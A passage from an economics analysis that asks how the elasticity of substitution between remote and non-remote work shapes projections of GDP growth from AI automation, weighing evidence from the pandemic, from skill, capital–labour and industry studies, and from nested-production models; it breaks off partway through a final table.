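How much the other inputs matter also depends on σ. When σ is 0.5 or less, it makes almost no difference whether AI supplies a hundred or a thousand times today's remote work, and a forecaster would do better to find out which tasks AI can take over and how many people can change jobs. The amount of remote work matters more as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.9, going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold increase raises output from 3.7 to 6.1 times today's level, still far below the ceiling of 42.

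When σ is well above 1, output becomes nearly proportional to R. At σ = 10, output is about 0.3 times R once R is large, so a tenfold error in the number of digital workers leads to almost a tenfold error in GDP. The share parameter α has a much smaller effect than the uncertainty about R. Raising α from 0.34 to 0.43 increases output from 303 to 393 when R is 1,000.

Near σ = 1, projected output is sensitive to every input. With R at 1,000, the same change in α nearly doubles output, from 10.5 to 19.5, and moving half of the displaced workers into non-remote work adds about 16 per cent.

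Barnett considers a doubling of output, a tenfold expansion and a hundredfold expansion, with decreasing confidence, and these require quite different elasticities. If half of the displaced workers move, output doubles once σ is slightly above 0.5. A tenfold expansion requires a σ of just under 1 if remote work rises a thousandfold, or about 1.3 if it rises a hundredfold. Someone who finds σ = 10 implausible could therefore still expect GDP to grow tenfold.

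The hundredfold expansion of output is harder to reach. Even with a thousandfold increase in remote work, it requires a σ of about 1.7. If the two kinds of work were perfect substitutes, remote work would have to increase almost 300-fold. If σ were 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's value, output would not double even if every displaced worker found a non-remote job.

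## Where the values of the elasticity come from

Economists have no established estimate of the elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work. Forecasters therefore borrow a value estimated for another pair of inputs and argue that the two pairs are similar enough. The values they could borrow span almost the whole range over which projected output goes from barely changing to growing several hundredfold.

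| Inputs or goods compared | Value of σ |
|---|---|
| People working remotely and people working in person, United States since 2008 | 12.9 |
| Days worked at home and days worked at the office | 3.0 to 7.4 |
| Skilled and unskilled workers | 0.6 to 0.9, or about 4 |
| Capital and labour | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Broad groups of occupations | 0.5, or above 1 |
| Food and other goods | 0.34 to 0.6 |
| Goods that industries buy from one another | close to 0 |

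### The pandemic

Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from 2020, when roughly a third of American workers suddenly switched to working remotely. If the economy needed remote and in-person work in nearly fixed proportions, moving this many people to remote work should have caused output to collapse. Real GDP fell by about 9.2 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had predicted. Millions of people also stopped working, and Barnett thinks this alone may explain much of the fall.

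The CES function turns this reasoning into a number. Suppose 5 per cent of work was remote at the start, an extra hour was worth the same in either place, and another third of all work then moved home. Remote work rises to 7.7 times its old level and in-person work falls by 35 per cent. Output drops by 32 per cent if σ is 0.5, 27 per cent if σ is 1, 11 per cent if σ is 4 and 4 per cent if σ is 12.9. A small fall in output therefore implies a large σ. Barnett fitted the function to American data since 2008 and got 12.9. He advises taking the exact figure "with a huge grain of salt", because the model is not very robust and covers a single country, but he thinks the data are broadly consistent with a value much greater than 1.

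But the pandemic mostly changed where people worked. An accountant who worked in an office in 2019 and at home in 2020 did work that the projection counts as remote in both years, so R, as the projection defines it, hardly changed. The fit measures how well accounting at home replaces accounting in an office, which has little bearing on how well accounting replaces bricklaying. The tasks that moved were also the easiest to move, since cleaners and firefighters could not work from home.

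Productivity changed at the same time. Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2021), in *The work-from-home technology boon*, point out that social distancing made office work so much less productive that working from home became the better option. This productivity loss lowered output for a reason unrelated to substitution, which would make σ look too small. But people also bought equipment and learned to work from home. In a fit that leaves out this improvement, its effect would appear as substitutability and make σ look too large.

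Government stimulus also complicates the estimate, because it supported output while people were changing how they worked. Critics say this inflates σ. The size of that error is unclear, because fear and lockdowns also cut spending, and stimulus partly offset a fall in demand that had nothing to do with substitution. The bias from mismeasured quality is more clearly upward. A video consultation may be worse than an examination in a clinic, but the statistics may have counted the two as much the same. If so, true output fell by more than measured output, and σ is lower than the fitted value. Barnett accepts this point and gives it as a reason to look for other evidence.

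Barnett also considers that output might have held up because a large share of work could be remote all along, and people had been going to the office for a small gain in productivity. He argues that which reading of the data is right should not matter much, because a large remote share would leave more work for AI to take over, and automation would have very large effects either way.

Under the formula, Barnett's reply holds for a doubling of output, but the tenfold expansion he considers more likely would still need a much higher elasticity. Adding a third of workers to the 5 per cent already at home gives about 38 per cent. That is close to the 37 per cent of jobs that Dingel and Neiman thought people could do from home, and not far above the 34 per cent of tasks in the projection, so the pandemic gives no reason to assume a much larger share. At σ = 0.5, with half of the displaced workers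 changing jobs, a remote share of 37 per cent lets output roughly double. For output to rise tenfold, 75 per cent of work would have to be remote at that elasticity, and 87 per cent at σ = 0.3. Even measured by wages, Dingel and Neiman's share is only 46 per cent.

About a third of workers switched to working from home, although only 13 per cent of occupations have all five of their most important tasks in the remote group, which suggests some real substitution. Many of these workers probably had in-person tasks, which they must have replaced with remote ones, passed to a colleague or left undone. If replacement was common, people can do without in-person work more easily than lists of tasks imply. But a few quarters of GDP data cannot separate replacement from postponement, and the 13 per cent is a share of occupations rather than of workers.

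### Days at home and days at the office

A more careful estimate of the same kind of substitution comes mostly from pre-pandemic data. *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2020) models people in occupations that allow telework, who divide their working days between home and the office. Each office day requires a commute, which is longer for people who live further away. The more days these people work at home compared with people who live nearby, the more easily home days must substitute for office days. In the 2023 draft, the estimated elasticity is 3.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.002 to 6.105.

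Days worked at home and days worked on site are clearly not perfect substitutes. If they were, most people would choose the cheaper kind all week. But before the pandemic, about 40 per cent of American workers did some of their work at home, while only about 5 per cent worked mainly there. Davis and colleagues suggest that most jobs mix tasks that go better at home, such as long stretches of concentration, with tasks that go better in company, such as starting a joint project. They therefore call the two kinds of day complementary, although an elasticity of 3.6 makes them substitutes in the usual sense.

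The estimate is sensitive to how errors in reported commuting times are handled. In conference slides from July 2021, also called *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and Its Consequences*, the same economists related the balance of office and home days to commuting time for 1,771 workers. The plain regression gave an elasticity of about 3. Correcting for the reporting errors raised it to between 4.5 and 7.4, depending on the assumed correlation between the errors in two reports of the same commute. Their later paper, *Winners and Losers from the Work-from-Home Technology Boon* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory 2024), still uses a range of values. It finds that better work-from-home technology raises house prices and so hurts people who cannot telework, by 1 to 9 per cent of their consumption depending on this elasticity.

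Like the pandemic fit, these studies compare places of work. A day of an accountant's work in one place should replace a day of the same accountant's work in another more easily than a day of accounting replaces a day of plumbing, so 3.6 is probably more useful as an upper limit than as a central estimate. Barnett's optimistic value of 10 is above the top of the confidence interval.

### Skilled and unskilled workers

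Barnett also supports a high value by pointing to the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, which he considers relevant because remote work uses the brain rather than the muscles. He cites a meta-analysis that pools 682 estimates from 72 papers. Most of the estimates lay between 1 and 3, but correcting for publication bias suggested a true value closer to 4. The final version of the meta-analysis, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), gives an average of 4 and a lower bound of 2, with smaller values in developing countries.

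Three years earlier, the same four economists had put the elasticity below 1 rather than above it. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, analysed 729 estimates from 76 studies and concluded that the American elasticity was between 0.6 and 0.9. The two versions draw on much the same literature but correct different quantities for publication bias.

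Researchers usually regress the relative wages of skilled and unskilled workers on their relative numbers, which gives an estimate of −1/σ that they must invert to get σ. Publication bias arises because researchers and journals prefer results that are statistically significant and have the expected sign. In the 2021 version of their paper, Havranek and colleagues assume that this preference applies to σ, so small and negative estimates of σ are missing from the literature and the published average is too high. The 2024 version applies the preference to 1/σ instead. Small estimates of 1/σ, which correspond to large values of σ, are then missing, and the published average implies too low an elasticity. Measurement error has the opposite effect, because noisy data on the numbers of workers shrink the coefficient towards zero and inflate σ, but Havranek and colleagues find that publication bias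 is stronger.

The later approach seems better for studies that estimate 1/σ, because researchers look at the coefficient and its standard error when deciding whether a regression has worked. But when the coefficient is small, small changes in it produce large changes in σ. Coefficients of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 imply that σ is 2, 4 and 10 respectively. A correction that looks modest in the regression can therefore have an enormous effect on the projection, where raising σ from 0.75 to 4 increases the rise in output from threefold to more than two hundredfold.

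Skill is also an imperfect stand-in for whether work can be done remotely. Surgeons and dentists are highly skilled but work in person, whereas data-entry clerks need no degree and could work from anywhere. In the 2021 data, the estimates average 2.91 when researchers define skill by a college degree and 1.26 when they define it by occupation, which is a better match because it is closer to a division between kinds of work. Giving every study equal weight narrows the gap to 2.35 against 1.80, but the occupational definition still gives the lower value. None of these averages is corrected for bias.

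The measured elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers also reflects the fact that, when graduates become plentiful, some take jobs that people without degrees used to do, such as driving or waiting at tables. An AI system confined to a computer cannot wait at tables, however cheap it becomes. So even if 4 is right for skilled and unskilled workers, it is probably too high for remote and non-remote work.

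### Food and other goods

For his pessimistic case, Barnett chose food as the hardest good to replace. Extra housing or transport does little for someone who is starving. Some substitution still occurs, because people who can afford it spend more on better food instead of buying only the calories they need. He uses 0.5, a typical value in studies that have to assume an elasticity.

This figure comes from *What Measure of Inflation Should a Developing Country Central Bank Target?* (Anand, Prasad and Zhang, 2015), a study of whether central banks in poorer countries should aim to stabilise an index that includes food prices. Households there spend much of their income on food, so the model needs a value for how they respond when food prices change. The values run from 0.34 to 0.6, depending on how the model treats the minimum that people need to eat. They are calibration choices, picked to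 make the model behave sensibly, and seem to rest more on judgement than on measurement.

How a poor household chooses between rice and everything else is weak evidence of how an American hospital combines administration with nursing. The importance of food also does not make 0.5 a natural minimum, because some production processes allow less substitution than a poor household's food budget. The pessimistic case could therefore be too optimistic, and we cannot judge how likely that is from the reasons for choosing food.

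### Capital and labour

Economists have studied substitution between capital and labour far more thoroughly. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average is 0.9 when each study counts equally, close to the Cobb–Douglas value of 1. They attribute this high average to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and equations that omit the condition for how much capital a firm should use. Correcting for publication bias alone lowers the average to 0.5, and correcting for the other two problems as well lowers it to 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also cite two recent studies with somewhat higher estimates. Oberfield and Raval find values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young finds about 0.4 to 0.5.

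Jones and Tonetti then argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. They use a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks, each performed by either people or machines. If wages rise, a restaurant that wants to use less labour can respond in two ways. It can keep the same division of tasks and rely a little more on those the machines do, though the elasticity between tasks limits this shift. It can also buy a dishwashing machine, which moves a whole task from people to capital. An economist who compares wages with the quantities of capital and labour observes both responses together. The measured elasticity is therefore an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, which is how Jones and Tonetti justify their baseline of 0.3.

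The argument holds within their model, but the higher number may suit the formula for remote work better. Its inputs are two broad kinds of work whose uses can change, much like capital and labour. If remote work became very cheap, banks might close some branches and serve more customers online. That would be like buying the dishwasher, and a formula with only R and N can represent such changes only through σ. On this reasoning, the estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 are a better guide than lower values.

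Jones and Tonetti assume the same elasticity between every pair of tasks, which would make evidence about one division of the economy apply to any other. If some tasks replace each other much more easily than others, the average across the tasks that people and machines do today may not match the value for remote and non-remote work. The capital–labour evidence makes a value such as 4 or 10 harder to believe, but it also comes from a different pair of inputs than remote and non-remote work.

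### Occupations and industries

An elasticity between different kinds of work would be a closer match. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 for their projections to 2030. They take this value from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who assumed it in 2022 based on Anders Humlum's 2019 estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They also acknowledge estimates above 1, including one based on occupations by Burstein, Morales and Vogel. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti that uses 0.3, and the two appeared only six months apart, so the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 is clearly a judgement that can vary even for the same economist.

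Humlum's estimate is for whole groups of occupations, but Korinek and colleagues apply it to each performance of a task. In their model, contract reviews by AI and by a lawyer are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5. That seems much too low for two services that a client might hardly be able to tell apart. The value is more plausible for their division between cognitive occupations and all others, but that division differs from the one between remote and non-remote work, because their cognitive group, which contains 62.4 per cent of workers, includes nurses and schoolteachers.

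The lowest values come from studies of what industries buy from one another. Enghin Atalay's 2017 estimates for American industries are close to zero, which makes sense for many products. A carmaker, for example, still needs the same number of tyres per car when steel gets cheaper. In their work on the oil shocks, Baqaee and Farhi use 0.001 between the goods that an industry buys from others, 0.5 between those goods and the industry's own labour and capital, and 0.9 for consumers choosing among the products of different industries.

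These figures are further evidence against treating 0.5 as a minimum. σ for the whole economy need not be close to zero, because consumers can still switch between products. But the elasticity for consumers, 0.9, is also below 1. If that estimate is about right, a value of σ far above 1 would have to come from flexibility inside production, where Atalay finds very little.

### Computers' share of income

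Computing provides a different kind of evidence because it has already become abundant. If σ is below 1, computing's share of income should have fallen. Jones and Tonetti use official data for American private business to calculate computers' share of factor income, which is the part of the value of output that goes to their owners as a return. The share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. They interpret the fall as exactly what an elasticity below 1 would produce.

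The fall in computers' share of income fits their argument, but it is too small for an elasticity as low as 0.3. The income of computers relative to that of all other inputs fell by about 31 per cent. If the relative quantity of computing rose tenfold over the same years, the cost-share rule gives a ρ of about −0.16 and a σ of 0.86. If it rose a thousandfold, σ was 0.95. With σ at 0.3, even a tenfold rise would have cut the share of income from 4.3 per cent to about 0.02 per cent.

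Computers have kept taking over new tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's model allows the income from these new uses to make up for shrinking income from old ones. If σ is 0.3, the new uses must have offset almost all of an enormous decline in income from the old ones. That is possible, since people now use computers to watch films, find their way around cities and pay for lunch. But the income share then reflects both substitution and new uses, so the share alone is not enough to determine the elasticity between tasks. The combined elasticity was above 1 in the late 1990s, when the share was rising, and slightly below 1 after 2000.

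The choice among these elasticities for remote work depends on how many new uses people would find for it once it was cheap. If remote work increases a thousandfold and nobody changes jobs, output rises by 19 per cent at σ = 0.3 but about eightfold at σ = 0.95. The history of computing is better evidence for the higher elasticity than Jones and Tonetti's use of it suggests, provided that people would keep finding new uses for cheap remote work as they have for cheap computing.

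The AI boom may already be reversing the fall in computers' share of factor income. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent. This is consistent with the fall to 3.0 per cent, because investment is what firms spend on new equipment in a given period, whereas factor income is what the whole stock of equipment, old and new, earns in that period. A haulage company that doubles its spending on lorries does not immediately double its earnings from them, and may never do so if it has bought too many.

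The two figures also cover different assets. Epoch AI adds up purchases of computers above their trend from 2015 to 2022, data centre construction, and its own estimate for networking equipment. The total therefore leaves out much ordinary office computing and includes buildings.

In the long run the two measures should move together. If firms kept spending an extra 0.7 per cent of GDP every year and only broke even, the income from that equipment would eventually have to rise by about as much. Computers' share would then rise from 3.0 to about 3.7 per cent, reversing roughly half of its fall since 2000.

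Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. When something gets cheaper and people spend a larger share of income on it, the combined elasticity is above 1. The recent figures call for some caution because they cover spending by firms that expect future demand, and AI has gained new abilities at the same time. But if the income share also starts to rise, the test that Jones and Tonetti propose will no longer support a low elasticity.

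### What a direct estimate would need

A direct estimate would have to classify work by task rather than by where people do it, so that an accountant who starts working from home does not count as new remote work. It would also need the hours and price of each kind of work. Prices are hard to measure because employers pay for jobs, not tasks. A nurse earns the same hourly wage for writing up notes as for changing a dressing. Researchers could perhaps infer the prices by comparing pay across occupations that mix the two kinds of work differently, if they could also account for differences between the workers in those occupations.

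The harder requirement is a change in the price of remote work that isn't caused by a change in demand for it. If firms want more remote work, its pay and quantity both rise, and a regression on such data could make substitution look weaker than it is. A better case would be the arrival of fast internet in a country with many inexpensive accountants, which would make remote work cheaper for American firms without changing the supply of American nurses.

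AI is becoming good at different remote tasks at different times, which is starting to provide new cases for estimating the elasticity. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. To estimate an elasticity from such changes, researchers would need to know how many hours of human work the AI replaced, how good the results were and what they cost.

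The effects should be large enough to detect if σ is far from 1. If the relative price of remote work falls by 10 per cent, relative spending on it falls by about 5 per cent at σ = 0.5 and rises by about 11 per cent at σ = 2. Distinguishing 0.75 from 1 is much harder, because spending falls by only 2.6 per cent at σ = 0.75 and stays the same at σ = 1. Ordinary changes in demand could easily hide a difference that small.

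Estimating the elasticity would require data on whole regions or countries, because a study of individual firms would miss substitution by consumers, even with good price data. The data would have to cover a period long enough for firms to reorganise, and researchers would have to separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of higher incomes.

Researchers should also run the regression in both directions. Errors in the data make σ look too small when they regress quantities on prices, and too large when they regress prices on quantities and invert the result. In the data that Havranek and colleagues collected on skilled and unskilled workers, the direct estimates average 1.10 and the inverted ones 2.65.

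## Why a measured elasticity may not hold for a thousandfold change

A thousandfold increase in remote work amounts to nearly 700 successive increases of one per cent, and using a CES function means assuming that firms respond to the last just as they did to the first. This assumption causes little error when inputs change by a few per cent, because any smooth production function is close to a CES function over a short enough range. Over a long range, two economies with the same σ today can end up with very different output.

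### Accountants and bricklayers

The March 2025 critique of Barnett's projection shows this with a small model. An accounting firm and a bricklaying firm each use both remote and non-remote work, and a final producer, which can also stand for consumers, combines their output. Although each of the three has its own CES function with a constant elasticity, the elasticity between remote and non-remote work for the whole economy is not constant.

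Suppose remote work makes up 99 per cent of accounting's costs and 1 per cent of bricklaying's, and accounting receives 34 per cent of final spending. The elasticity between remote and other work is 0.01 within each firm, so the two combine in almost fixed proportions. The final producer's elasticity between accounting and bricklaying is 10.

If the price of remote work falls by one per cent, neither firm noticeably changes its mix of work. But accounting becomes 0.99 per cent cheaper and bricklaying only 0.01 per cent cheaper, so the relative price of accounting falls by 0.98 per cent, and the final producer buys 9.8 per cent more accounting relative to bricklaying. Accounting employs about 98 per cent of all remote work and hardly any of the non-remote work, so R/N for the whole economy rises by 9.6 per cent. The economy's σ is therefore 9.6, although neither firm can replace one kind of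 work with the other.

Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, give the exact formula for two inputs and any number of firms. To write it for two firms, let s be remote work's current share of all costs, s_a and s_b its shares in accounting and bricklaying, and q accounting's share of final spending. With θ_a, θ_b and θ_c as the elasticities of accounting, bricklaying and the final producer,

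σ = w_a·θ_a + w_b·θ_b + w_c·θ_c

w_a = q·s_a(1 − s_a) / [s(1 − s)]

w_b = (1 − q)·s_b(1 − s_b) / [s(1 − s)]

w_c = [q(s_a − s)² + (1 − q)(s_b − s)²] / [s(1 − s)]

The three weights add up to 1, so σ is a weighted average of the three elasticities. A firm's own elasticity counts for more if the firm uses a fair amount of both inputs, since a firm that uses only one has nothing to substitute. The final producer's elasticity counts for more if the firms' mixes of work differ a lot, since switching between firms with the same mix would leave R/N unchanged. In the example, the final producer's weight is 96 per cent.

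All of these weights depend on cost shares, which change as R grows. As remote work gets cheaper, the final producer buys mostly accounting, so q approaches 1. Little spending is then left to shift from other products to accounting, so the final producer's weight approaches zero and σ falls from 9.6 towards accounting's own elasticity of 0.01.

The critique compares four sets of parameters, all starting with σ near 10. The outputs below come from solving its equations exactly, with output starting at 1 and non-remote work held fixed.

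| Remote share of costs, accounting and bricklaying | Elasticity within firms | Elasticity between products | Initial σ | Output at R × 100 | Output at R × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 31 | about 300 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.25 | 10 | 9.6 | 31 | about 230 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.01 | 10 | 9.6 | 31 | about 60 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.01 | 44 | 10.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The first row reproduces Barnett's optimistic case. For the third row, the critique reports about a 50-fold increase instead of 60-fold, probably because it approximates the solution in small steps.

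After a hundredfold increase in remote work, the first three economies still have nearly the same output. An economist who had observed the whole increase could not tell from output which of them would soon stop growing. The third economy's output stops growing when remote work reaches about 190 times its starting level, and the fourth's stops after a roughly fourfold increase.

The third and fourth economies differ in how much non-remote work accounting needs. When remote work is nearly free, the economy puts its non-remote workers into accounting, where each supports the most output. In the fourth economy, non-remote work makes up 58 per cent of initial costs overall and 25 per cent in accounting, so output can rise by a factor of about 58/25, or 2.3. In the third, the share in accounting is only 1 per cent, and the same calculation gives 66. The actual ceiling is a little lower because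 accounting does not replace bricklaying perfectly.

This makes the ceiling extremely sensitive to the exact share of non-remote work, which hardly matters today. If accounting needed 0.1 per cent non-remote work instead of 1 per cent, the ceiling in the third economy would be about ten times higher. National statistics are unlikely to distinguish an industry that is 99 per cent remote from one that is 99.9 per cent remote, especially since both need some on-site work, such as cleaning offices and repairing servers.

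The fourth economy starts with a remote share of 42 per cent (0.34 × 0.75 + 0.66 × 0.25), not the 34 per cent that the critique gives for all four. The error makes little difference. Lowering accounting's share of spending to 18 per cent brings the remote share back to 34 per cent, and if the elasticity between products rises to 61 to keep σ at 10, the ceiling is 2.6.

### How plausible the parameters are

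The parameters are illustrative, and some are hard to believe. An elasticity of 44 between products means that if accounting became one per cent cheaper, people would buy 44 per cent more of it relative to bricklaying. Few people would substitute one for the other, because they meet different needs.

But the implausibility also counts against Barnett's optimistic value. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so σ can be 10 only if some firm or consumer has an elasticity of at least 10. None of the elasticities that Baqaee and Farhi use to study the oil shocks is above 0.9. If the same is true of remote and non-remote work, σ is below 1 today and will stay below 1 however much remote work there is, unless firms find new ways to produce things.

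Barnett's pandemic data cover roughly a twelvefold rise in the ratio of remote to in-person workers. If those data measured the right kind of substitution, they would be evidence against the fourth economy, which stalls after a fourfold rise, but we could not use them to distinguish between the first three.

The two-firm model can also make σ rise. With the cost shares of the first three rows, an elasticity of 10 within each firm and an elasticity of 0.5 between products, the economy's σ starts at 0.92. If σ stayed at 0.92, a thousandfold increase in remote work would raise output about sevenfold, but in the nested model output rises about 240-fold. As remote work gets cheaper, even the bricklaying firm replaces nearly all of its non-remote work, so the two firms end up using almost the same mix. The weight in σ then shifts from the elasticity between products to the elasticity within firms.

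Bricklaying can't be done remotely, so the critique's version is more realistic than this one for physical work. But the comparison shows that to forecast the effect of a very large change, a forecaster needs to know whether the economy can make things people want with almost no non-remote work. If both firms have elasticities below 1, they always need some non-remote work, and output has a ceiling however willing consumers are to substitute one product for the other. If accounting can do without non-remote work, and consumers are willing enough to take accounting in place of buildings, output has no ceiling. A forecaster can't tell from today's σ which case is true.

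### When a constant elasticity would be justified

Baqaee and Farhi derive the properties of an economy's production function from those of its individual producers, instead of assuming a function for the whole economy. They find that an economy made up entirely of CES producers usually does not have a CES function itself. One exception is an economy in which every producer and consumer has the same elasticity. σ then equals that common value at every quantity, regardless of who buys what from whom. The first row of the table is such a case. The real economy probably isn't, because estimates differ widely between food, industrial inputs and kinds of worker.

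Treating remote work as a single input creates another problem. According to Baqaee and Farhi, several inputs can be combined into one only if they all have the same elasticity with any given input outside the group, and even a slight change to an economy that meets this condition can break it. Engineering design and translation are both remote work, but design is of little use without people to build things, whereas a translated novel needs hardly any extra non-remote work. A thousandfold increase in R would therefore have a different effect if it were mostly translation than if it were mostly design, and the formula cannot represent this difference.

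Ignoring all this can cause only small errors when changes are small. Baqaee and Farhi re-examine how cheaper equipment affected the pay of skilled workers in the United States. Allowing for many industries instead of one lowers the elasticity between capital and highly skilled labour from 0.67 to 0.66, and that between capital and less skilled labour from 1.05 to 0.93. This reduces cheaper equipment's contribution to the growth of the pay gap by a fifth. A correction from 1.05 to 0.93 would matter more for a thousandfold change.

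### Reorganising work

So far we have treated each firm's technology as fixed. But a firm that can buy remote work for very little will look for ways of working that use more of it. At first it may only give its existing staff more help, and later it can redesign jobs or order standardised parts that need less fitting on site. The elasticity should therefore be higher once firms have had time to reorganise, as with the restaurant that buys a dishwashing machine.

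*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models one way this happens. A firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps. It can give several neighbouring steps to AI as a chain, and a person then checks only the final result. The expected time for a chain is the time to check the result divided by the probability that every step succeeds. If AI succeeds at each of two steps 90 per cent of the time and each check takes an hour, doing the steps separately takes 1/0.9 hours twice, or about 2.2 hours. Chaining them takes 1/0.81 hours, or about 1.2 hours. A firm may therefore give AI a step that, taken alone, would be cheaper for a person to do, because handing it to a person would interrupt the chain.

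A physical step in the middle of a process breaks a chain of automated steps, just as any other step that AI cannot do would. An AI might prepare a renovation from first enquiry to final drawings, but if someone has to measure the building halfway through, the work splits into two chains, each with its own check. A firm that sends someone to take every measurement at the start can automate the rest as a single chain. Demirer and colleagues compare workflows with the same share of steps that AI could help with, and find that firms use AI for fewer steps when those steps are scattered. That fits the model, but the evidence covers only jobs as they are now. They note that firms have not yet had enough time to reorganize jobs around AI for the changes to show in the data.

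The model also implies that substitution happens in jumps. Better AI lowers costs gradually until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then the firm reassigns several steps at once. An estimate of σ would be too low if the data came from between two jumps, and might be too high if they included one.

### Substitution between firms that cannot substitute

Demirer and colleagues also derive a CES function for the whole economy, although none of their firms can substitute one kind of labour for another once it has organised its work. Each firm needs labour to check AI output and labour to do steps manually, in fixed proportions. Firms differ in how well they can use AI, and only those that can cover their costs produce. When checking labour becomes cheaper relative to manual labour, firms that use AI less effectively, and so need more checking, can afford to operate. Their entry shifts the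 economy's mix of labour towards checking.

Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that many small producers, each using inputs in fixed proportions, could together behave like a Cobb–Douglas production function. As Baqaee and Farhi describe the result, each producer's elasticity of substitution is 0 and the economy's is 1. The result depends on the producers' input requirements following a double Pareto distribution.

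These results answer the objection that fixed proportions inside firms must mean fixed proportions for the economy, but they give much less support for a constant σ over a thousandfold change. Demirer and colleagues start from the CES function they want and work out what distribution of firms would produce it. They assume an elasticity below 1 rather than deriving its value. They also point out that their function is valid only along a single path, on which manual labour stays in fixed proportion to output. If manual labour were the scarce input, as non-remote work is in Barnett's projection, output on that path could not grow.

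Substitution between firms also runs out eventually. Cheap remote work makes the firms that rely on it most expand, but once they dominate the economy, there are no firms left that rely on it more. This happens in the critique's third economy, where accounting is the last firm. Substitution could continue if there were always a more remote firm to expand, but a real economy has a most remote industry, and that industry still needs some non-remote work.

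### Partial and full automation

A larger change is possible if machines learn to do the work that is holding output back. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, studies a task with two complementary sub-tasks. In the simplest version, machines replace people perfectly in the first sub-task and cannot do the second at all. While some people still work on the first, each additional machine frees someone for the second, so machines and people are perfect substitutes overall. Once everyone has moved to the second, additional machines cannot free anyone else, so the elasticity between machines and people drops from infinity to below 1, and output approaches a ceiling.

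The early stage is like the reallocation in Barnett's projection, except that everyone moves instead of half. The later stage is what remains of the pessimistic case once everyone has moved.

If machines can also do the second sub-task, even badly, the bottleneck is temporary. Firms first use machines where the machines have the greatest advantage. When machines become abundant enough, firms find it profitable to use some of them for the second sub-task too, and the elasticity between machines and people returns to infinity. Output can then grow in proportion to the number of machines.

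In Growiec's formulas, the bottleneck also lasts until machine work per person has increased by a factor of C^e, where C is how much better machines are at the first sub-task than at the second, relative to people, and e is the elasticity between the sub-tasks. If e is 0.5, the bottleneck lasts for a hundredfold increase when C is 10,000 and a thousandfold increase when C is a million. A projection that multiplies machine work by a thousand could therefore end inside the bottleneck or well beyond it.

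This elasticity is between people and machines, whereas Barnett's is between remote and non-remote work and could stay at 0.5 throughout. Under full automation, machines can also supply non-remote work, so N is no longer limited by the number of people. Growiec's version probably makes this limit look too easy to escape, because it lets the same machines move freely from one sub-task to the other. An AI that does accounting would need a robot body to lay bricks, and building a billion robots would itself take a great deal of non-remote work.

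Estimates disagree about whether the American elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is rising or falling. Growiec cites estimates, made with Jakub Mućk, that it has fallen since the 1980s, as would be expected under partial automation. Growiec also cites two other groups whose estimates suggest that it has risen, and considers it very unlikely that the late stage of full automation has already begun.

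### Fixed costs and the size of a task

The elasticity may also change because setting up AI for a task has a cost. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies automation in which a firm pays a fixed cost for each task, for example to train or fine-tune a model. A factory that inspects ten million parts a year can spread this cost over many inspections, but a workshop that inspects a few hundred cannot. Cheaper computing therefore makes automation worthwhile first for tasks done in large volume and later for those done in smaller volume.

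Applied to computer vision (AI that interprets images), the model projects that the technology will reach 23 per cent of firms, which account for 60 per cent of employment, by 2035. As automation spreads, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1. Labour's share of income first falls and then recovers, as the cost-share rule would predict when AI becomes cheaper. The elasticity probably falls partly because a small price cut at first makes many large tasks worth automating, while the tasks left at the end are too small or too badly suited to AI.

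In the projection by Lashkari and colleagues, the elasticity falls as the economy grows, even though a bigger economy has more tasks that are large enough to automate, which might seem to make substitution easier. Applying an estimate from the early years of adoption to later years would then overstate the elasticity, the same mistake that the critique attributes to Barnett.

In an earlier draft of the paper, from March 2026, Lashkari, Li, Qiu and Thompson projected that cheaper computing would raise real output by about 7 per cent by 2075. That figure covers computer vision alone, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of automating all remote work. Fixed costs may also matter less for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks without special training. But a firm still has to connect such a model to its own records and find out where it makes mistakes, which may not be worth the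 trouble for a task that comes up twice a year.

### Which way the elasticity is likely to move

σ rises over time as firms reorganise. In the first year or two after remote work became cheap, firms would mostly have the same jobs, buildings and equipment, so the low elasticities between fixed tasks would be the best guide. Over a decade or more, firms could redesign their work and new firms could replace old ones, so a higher value would be a better guide. Full automation would take even longer if factories first had to build robots, but it would have the largest effect because it removes the limit on N.

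In the critique's model, σ changes with the amount of remote work, R, and time matters only because R takes time to grow. If computing became cheap very quickly, σ could start to fall before firms had finished reorganising. The fixed costs in the work of Lashkari and colleagues also lower σ, but over decades, as fewer large tasks are left to automate.

The projection depends heavily on the size of R at which σ changes. The table below uses Barnett's share of 34 per cent, keeps non-remote work fixed, and lets σ change once, when remote work has grown tenfold.

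| σ up to R × 10 | σ beyond R × 10 | Output at R × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 303 |
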